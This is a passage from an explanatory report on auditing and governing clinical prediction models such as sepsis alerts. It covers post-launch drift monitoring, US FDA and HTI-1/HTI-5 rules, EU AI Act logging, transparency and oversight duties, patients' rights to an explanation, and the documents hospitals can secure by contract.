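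Because the alert's useful sensitivity is 29 percent, the committee in the invented case should not let nurses relax their usual checks for sepsis. The committee could suppress alerts for patients whose doctors are already treating them for sepsis, which would remove many late alerts without losing useful warnings. Raising the threshold would reduce the 186 false alarms, but the alert would then miss more of the 20 patients it is meant to help. If nurses cannot respond to 11 alerts for each timely warning, the committee should reject the alert.

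Before launch, the hospital should set a minimum level of performance below which it will switch the model off. Staff will find it easier to act on a limit they have already agreed on than to argue about one while patients are at risk. The audit report should also record near misses, because a mistake that a nurse caught at one hospital might harm a patient at another with fewer nurses.

### Monitoring the model after launch

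A model's performance can change even if no one changes the software. Wan and colleagues describe three basic kinds of change in the data. In covariate shift, the mix of patients or measurements changes, as when a hospital opens a cancer ward. In prior probability shift, the outcome becomes more or less common. In concept shift, the same inputs come to indicate a different risk. For example, if the hospital starts testing lactate in every patient, a lactate order no longer shows that a doctor was worried.

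Auditors can detect changes in the inputs within days, but they have to wait for outcomes to learn whether predictions have become worse, and then distinguish a real change from chance. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to use statistical process control, a manufacturing method that sets limits on normal variation. For the sepsis alert, 18.4 percent of 228 alerts were correct. With limits at three standard errors, later batches of 228 alerts should stay between about 11 and 26 percent, and a result outside that range should trigger an investigation.

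As in the septic shock example, a useful alert can appear to get worse because clinicians act on it. Suppose early treatment prevents sepsis in 10 of the 20 patients who received timely warnings. The alerts for those 10 patients then count as false alarms, even though they were correct. The table compares this case with one in which the model has deteriorated and misses 10 more cases of sepsis.

| Per 1,000 admissions | At launch | Staff prevent 10 cases | Model misses 10 more cases |
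|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis cases | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Caught | 42 | 32 | 32 |
| Missed | 28 | 28 | 38 |
| False alarms | 186 | 196 | 186 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 53% | 46% |
| Alerts that are right | 18% | 14% | 15% |

Sensitivity and the share of correct alerts fall in both cases, so neither measure distinguishes them. The numbers of sepsis cases and missed cases are more informative, although the hospital would need many more than 1,000 admissions to distinguish 60 cases from 70 with confidence. The auditors should also check what staff did after each apparent false alarm. If most of the additional patients received antibiotics soon after the alert and recovered, the alert may be working. A comparison with wards randomly assigned to have no alert would be stronger evidence.

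An evaluation of the second version of Epic's sepsis model covered four health systems that had all previously used the old alerts. Sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels after launch, so there is no sign that the new alerts prevented many cases, though they may have led to earlier treatment.

Acting on an alert can also make a model look better than it is. If a nurse responds by ordering a culture and a doctor prescribes antibiotics as a precaution, a patient whose organs are failing for another reason may then meet the definition of sepsis. The alert counts as correct because it prompted those orders. Harmful decisions can also improve a model's apparent accuracy, as in the radiotherapy example of self-fulfilling predictions. Monitoring should therefore include deaths, treatment times and unnecessary antibiotics, which depend less on how the hospital labels sepsis.

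Experts have not agreed on how often to audit clinical models or who should do it. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review, found no formal requirements for audit frequency and no harmonised guidance on the roles an audit team needs. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* lists as a research priority the question of which measurements should trigger action, and *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care* (Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues, 2024) describes the evidence on specific monitoring methods as sparse. A committee will have to set its own audit dates and limits for action. It should also repeat the audit whenever the vendor updates the model or the hospital changes how it orders tests.

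### How many hospitals test their models

In a 2023 American Hospital Association survey, 65 percent of US hospitals said they used predictive models. Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that 61 percent of these hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy on their own data, and 44 percent had evaluated them for bias. The federal health IT office's summary of the 2024 survey gives higher figures, about four in five for accuracy and three in four for bias. These figures are self-reported, and "evaluated" could mean anything from a full audit to a single AUROC calculation.

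Imaging tools seem to have had less scrutiny. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) reports that about a quarter of hospitals used FDA-cleared AI imaging tools in 2022, with little comprehensive piloting or monitoring. Even well-resourced hospitals differ in how they review AI tools. Becker's Hospital Review's *Academic medical centers grapple with AI governance* describes a study in which some academic centres had thorough review procedures, while at others one person decided without consistent requirements.

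A device can receive FDA clearance without being tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the 1,357 AI devices cleared by December 2025 to registered prospective trials. Three of those 34 had trials that measured outcomes such as death, illness or readmission.

Yesil (2026) makes the stronger claim that clinicians' oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a short article about a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments. Nearly all the projects had involved doctors during development and testing, but no study reported a formal mechanism for clinicians to oversee the model after launch. Yesil does not name the review or the hospitals.

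The finding covers only what the researchers reported, so oversight may have existed but gone unmentioned. Papers on clinical models often omit such details. In *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, 32 of 50 studies reported only technical performance, not workflow or adoption. Twelve deployments are also too few to represent hospitals in general. The review still gives a committee good reason to ask a vendor's existing customers who checks the model now, and to request the latest results.

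### What an audit can guarantee without a mechanism

An audit can measure, within a margin of error, how often a particular version of a model was right for the hospital's patients during a given period, and how early its warnings came. This works even if nobody knows why the inputs are associated with the outcome. Medicine already monitors drugs such as lithium in this way, and *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance* proposes similar surveillance for algorithms. If the hospital introduces the alert on randomly chosen wards, it can also estimate whether the alert improves patients' outcomes.

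No audit can guarantee that a failure will never happen. If auditors test a model on 300 patients of a certain kind and find no errors, the true error rate for such patients could still be as high as 1 percent. Auditors can test only for failures they think of or that appear in the data. An audit, like a SHAP plot, does not show that changing one of the model's inputs would help a patient.

Performance can also deteriorate after the audit, and knowing why an input is predictive helps to anticipate when. Accurate new thermometers should make little difference to an alert that relies on fever, but if the hospital starts testing lactate in every patient, an alert that relies on whether a lactate test was ordered will become weaker. A hospital that does not know which kind of input its alert relies on has to retest the alert after either change.

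## Meeting legal requirements for explanation and records

An auditor can check only what someone has disclosed or stored. Laws in the United States and the European Union require vendors and hospitals to provide some of this material, but the rules use similar words for different things. A doctor reading a model's recommendation and a patient refused a service are entitled to different information, and neither is entitled to a log of past scores.

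### When US decision support counts as a medical device

In December 2016, Congress removed some medical software from the legal definition of a device, which means its developers do not need the FDA's permission to sell it. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current reading of that exemption. The software must meet all four of these conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
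2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Software for patients or their carers does not qualify.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The first condition excludes the chest X-ray models. For models that use health record data, the fourth condition is usually the hardest to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language what the software is for, which inputs it needs, how its algorithm works, which data they built it on and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also flag missing or unusual patient data for the clinician. To follow these recommendations, developers need an explanation of the model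 and a record of its validation.

An opaque model that fails the fourth condition is still legal, but it is a device, so its developer generally has to submit it for FDA review. That review rarely involves a trial on patient outcomes, as Lunde's count of cleared products showed.

The January 2026 guidance replaced a stricter version from 2022. Under the old version, software that gave one specific recommendation instead of a list of options failed the third condition. The FDA now says it will not enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The agency also relaxed its position on risk scores for a specific disease, which it had previously treated as devices.

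Time-critical decisions remain a reason to regulate software as a device. The 2022 guidance dealt with them mainly under the third condition. The new version connects them to the fourth, because a clinician who must act at once has no time for review. A score that estimates ten-year heart risk at a routine appointment could therefore qualify for the exemption. The invented hospital's sepsis alert probably could not, even if it were a simple point score, because it is meant to prompt an urgent assessment.

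The fourth condition concerns only what the developer intends and provides, so a vendor can meet it with a clear description that nobody opens. The experiments on heat maps suggest that clinicians who look at an explanation may still follow wrong advice. The guidance also does not bind the courts. A committee should ask each vendor whether it considers its product a device and, if not, how a nurse on a busy ward would review the basis of a recommendation.

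### The rise and removal of the 31 source attributes

Another US requirement came from the certification programme for electronic record software. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), runs the programme. Certification is voluntary for developers, but nearly all US acute care hospitals outside the federal system use certified software.

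The HTI-1 rule added a requirement to describe predictive tools. According to ONC's *HTI Timeline Fact Sheet* (2023), the requirement took effect on 1 January 2025. Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026) explains that it covered tools that developers supplied as part of their certified software, so a model that a hospital bought elsewhere could fall outside it.

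Developers had to give users 31 facts about each tool, called source attributes in the rule and a model card by most people. These covered the tool's developer, funding, intended use, known risks, training data, validation, performance and planned maintenance. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) also lists out-of-scope uses, and notes that users had to be able to access a plain-language description from within the software. Developers also had to manage the tool's risks. The model card described the model as a whole. It did not explain individual patients' scores, and developers did not have to claim that any input caused the outcome.

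In December 2025, less than a year after the duty began, HHS proposed to abolish it. The final rule, HTI-5, appeared on 28 October 2026. GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* confirms that the rule takes effect on 28 December 2026, except for three instructions that take effect on 1 January 2027. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that the model card and the risk management duty both end on 28 December. Hospitals should save copies of their existing model cards before then.

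HHS gave four reasons in its proposal:

- Most clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, and HHS knew of no public evidence that anyone had opened one.
- The expected savings and benefits had not appeared.
- Developers of certified software objected that other technology companies selling similar tools had no such duty.
- Removing the burden would encourage innovation.

According to Nonalgorithmic, ONC again cited the cards' lack of use and their cost in the final rule, and added that the safety of algorithms was a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination.

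A large majority of commenters opposed the change. TechTarget reports that the American Hospital Association was among them. Some commenters pointed out that the cards' main readers were the people who buy and oversee software, not doctors at the bedside. This is a strong reply to the first reason, because a committee might read a card once, before approving a model, and never need it during a patient's care.

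California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, answered all four reasons in a letter (California Department of Justice, 2026). In 2022 his office had begun asking hospitals how they dealt with racial and ethnic bias in commercial decision tools. Many hospitals relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was unbiased, and they generally knew little about how vendors built their models. Some had removed race from the data but did not report checking whether this reduced bias. Bonta argued that if clinicians found the cards hard to use, HHS should improve them. He also thought that certification should set a standard for the industry, so HHS should not lower it just because other companies did not have the same duties.

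The letter also cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), in which about 90 percent of more than 150 respondents rated transparency as important. The survey shows demand among CHAI's own members, but it doesn't show that a card ever changed a hospital's decision. HHS's evidence is no better, because the duty was less than a year old when HHS proposed to end it, and a hospital that rejected a model after reading its card would have had little reason to say so publicly. Nobody seems to have measured whether the cards improved purchasing decisions.

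HHS did reverse another part of the proposal. It had planned to drop all 13 privacy and security criteria, but kept them after most commenters objected. Small and rural hospitals were the most worried because they had the least power to secure privacy and security features by contract, according to Gayed (2026) in *HHS Cut 14 Health IT Rules, Not 34*, an investment newsletter that welcomes the removal of the cards. The same hospitals will now have to negotiate for information about models.

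### What remains in US law

HHS removed parts of the certification criterion for decision support and kept the rest. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) lists the removed paragraphs, and the existing provision on user feedback is not among them. Under that provision, the software must let users comment on a recommendation and let the hospital export those comments with the action taken, the user, the date and the location (ONC, *Decision support interventions*, 2025). The provision covers "evidence-based" interventions, such as a reminder that follows a guideline, but not predictive models.

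Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act also requires health providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination. To comply, a hospital needs a list of each model's inputs. The model card was one source of this information, and Bonta objected that HHS was removing it while leaving the duty in place.

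A list of a model's inputs is not enough to find discrimination. The cost-prediction algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues audited did not use race as an input, so a hospital could comply with its duty to identify inputs such as race and still miss the kind of racial bias they found.

### Logging, transparency and oversight under the EU AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act of 2024 apply to "high-risk" systems. Under the current wording, set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a system is high-risk if it is a product, or a safety component of a product, that falls under certain EU product laws and needs an outside body's assessment before sale. These products include medical devices. EU device law requires such an assessment for most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, so most clinical prediction models sold in Europe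 for those purposes will count as high-risk.

A system is also generally high-risk if the Act lists its use in Annex III. The listed uses include triage of emergency patients, public authorities' decisions about who is eligible for healthcare services, and the pricing of health insurance. A triage model could qualify in both ways.

These duties do not apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them. The regulation is dated 8 July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, and entered into force on 27 July (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*).

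| Kind of high-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as emergency triage | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires vendors to build high-risk systems that automatically log events throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people spot risks and monitor the system in use. Under a separate article, the hospital must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Article 12 does not explicitly require a clinical log to record every patient's score and the inputs behind it. A vendor might therefore comply even if a patient's family could not find out from the log what score the doctor saw. In many countries, patients also have years to bring a claim, much longer than the six-month minimum.

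Article 13 requires the vendor to make the system transparent enough for the hospital to interpret its output and use it properly. The vendor's instructions must cover the intended purpose, accuracy, known risks, required input data and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups of patients. They must also include information that helps explain the output, where the system can provide it. The article does not prescribe a method, so a SHAP chart is neither required nor automatically sufficient.

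Article 14 requires systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Staff must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These provisions call for an explanation good enough to support a clinician's decision to disagree with the model. A staff test of the kind described earlier is needed to check whether clinicians disagree at the right times.

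The EU may reduce these duties for medical devices before they take effect. A new provision, Article 2(13), allows it to limit specific duties where device law already gives equal or better protection, as long as overall protection does not fall. The European Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and duties this affects. In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate revision of device law that would exempt medical devices from most of the Act's direct requirements. European hospitals should check whether the rules have changed before they rely on Articles 12 to 14 in a negotiation.

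### Patients' rights to an explanation in the EU

Article 86 of the AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a hospital bases a decision about them on a high-risk system's output. The right applies if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or rights. If asked, the hospital must clearly describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

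The right to an explanation covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as software that places a patient at the back of an emergency queue. It does not cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device, so a patient whose oncologist followed such a model could not invoke the right, even if the decision mattered more than a place in the queue.

Data protection law already gives a narrower group of people a right to information. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), someone subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria suggested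 poor creditworthiness. The customer wanted to know how the check had produced that result.

The court held that the person must be able to understand which of their data the system used and how it used them. A complex formula would not be enough, nor would a detailed account of every computational step. It might be enough to show how far different personal data would have changed the result. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A national law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

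A clinician usually makes the final decision in a hospital, so many clinical models fall outside this right. But in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the same court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If nurses at a hospital almost always follow a model's score when they allocate appointments, a patient could argue that producing the score was itself an automated decision.

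The court's suggestion amounts to a counterfactual explanation, and in medicine such explanations need a warning. Suppose an automated system refused the patient in the insulin example a place on a prevention programme. Telling her that her score would have been lower without the prescription might satisfy the court, but the hospital should add that this is no reason to stop taking the drug.

### Whether any rule requires a biological mechanism

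| Rule | Who must show what to whom | What it calls for |
|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth condition | A developer that wants the exemption must let clinicians review the basis of each recommendation. | A model explanation and a record of validation |
| HTI-1, until 28 December 2026 | Developers of certified record software must give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply. | A record |
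| Section 1557 | Hospitals must identify tools that use certain personal characteristics, and may have to show federal civil rights officials what they did. | A record of inputs and of steps against discrimination |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Vendors must build in automatic logs, which hospitals keep and authorities can request. | A record |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Vendors must give hospitals instructions and performance figures. | Evidence of association, and a model explanation where the system can provide one |
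| AI Act, Article 14 | Vendors must enable hospital staff to interpret, override and stop the system. | A model explanation |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Hospitals must tell affected people what role the system played in a decision. | An explanation of the decision |
| GDPR and C-203/22 | Whoever makes an automated decision must tell the person how it used their data. | A model explanation for that person's case |

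None of these rules requires anyone to show how the body produces the outcome. This includes the FDA's fourth condition, although a doctor could expect the "basis" of a recommendation to include a medical reason. For example, a doctor can independently review a recommendation to prescribe lithium by reading the trials, without knowing how the drug works.

Under 2020 EU guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical device software, manufacturers must demonstrate a "valid clinical association" between the software's output and the patient's condition. They must also show that the software processes its inputs correctly and that its output is clinically useful. They can support the association with published studies or their own data, and do not have to prove a mechanism.

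Evidence about causes becomes relevant when a vendor makes a causal claim. For example, a vendor that advertises fewer deaths from sepsis needs evidence, ideally from a trial, that using its alert reduces deaths. Saying only that a score predicts sepsis is a smaller claim. Hospitals should read the stated purpose closely because it determines much of the evidence that a regulator will expect.

### Documents to secure by contract

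Nonalgorithmic recommends that US hospitals write the 31 attributes into their purchase agreements and require them again with every model update. It also recommends that they keep their own record of which alerts staff overrode and how long each review took.

Medicare's WISeR pilot, in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatments in advance, shows why records should include the AI's decisions as well as the final ones. Records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation obtained through a lawsuit show that the AI in Texas approved 62 percent of requests, and that human review raised the figure to 84 percent. Reviewers had therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that the AI had not. Nobody could have calculated this from the final decisions alone.

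A small hospital may not be able to negotiate every item below on its own. It could ask for the same terms as a larger customer, or negotiate through a purchasing group. If it has to choose, it should put the log and the right to test first, because it can use them to check many of the vendor's other claims.

| Document or right | What the contract should specify |
|---|---|
| Statement of purpose and legal status | The patients, users and decisions the model is for. Whether the vendor treats it as a device in each country, with the clearance or certificate if so, and the reasoning if not. |
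| Model card | All 31 attributes, including who funded the model, with a new card for each version. |
| List of inputs | Every feature and where it comes from, marking those that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and those that record clinicians' actions. |
| Validation reports | The definition of the outcome, the dates and places of the data, calibration, and results for subgroups and for predictions made before treatment. |
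| Log of scores | For each score, the patient, time, inputs, model version and threshold, and whether staff saw it. The hospital should be able to export the log and keep it for as long as a patient could bring a claim. |
| Right to test | Permission to run the model silently, submit altered records and share the results with other hospitals and regulators. |
| Notice of changes | Warning before an update, a description of what changed, and access to the old version for investigating past cases. |
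| Help with patients' requests | The information needed to explain a decision within the legal deadline, and a promise to give disputed trade secrets to the authority or court. |
| Incident and monitoring reports | Prompt notice of serious faults at any customer's site, and regular performance results. |
| Access after the contract ends | Continued access to the logs and documents if the hospital changes supplier or the vendor closes. |
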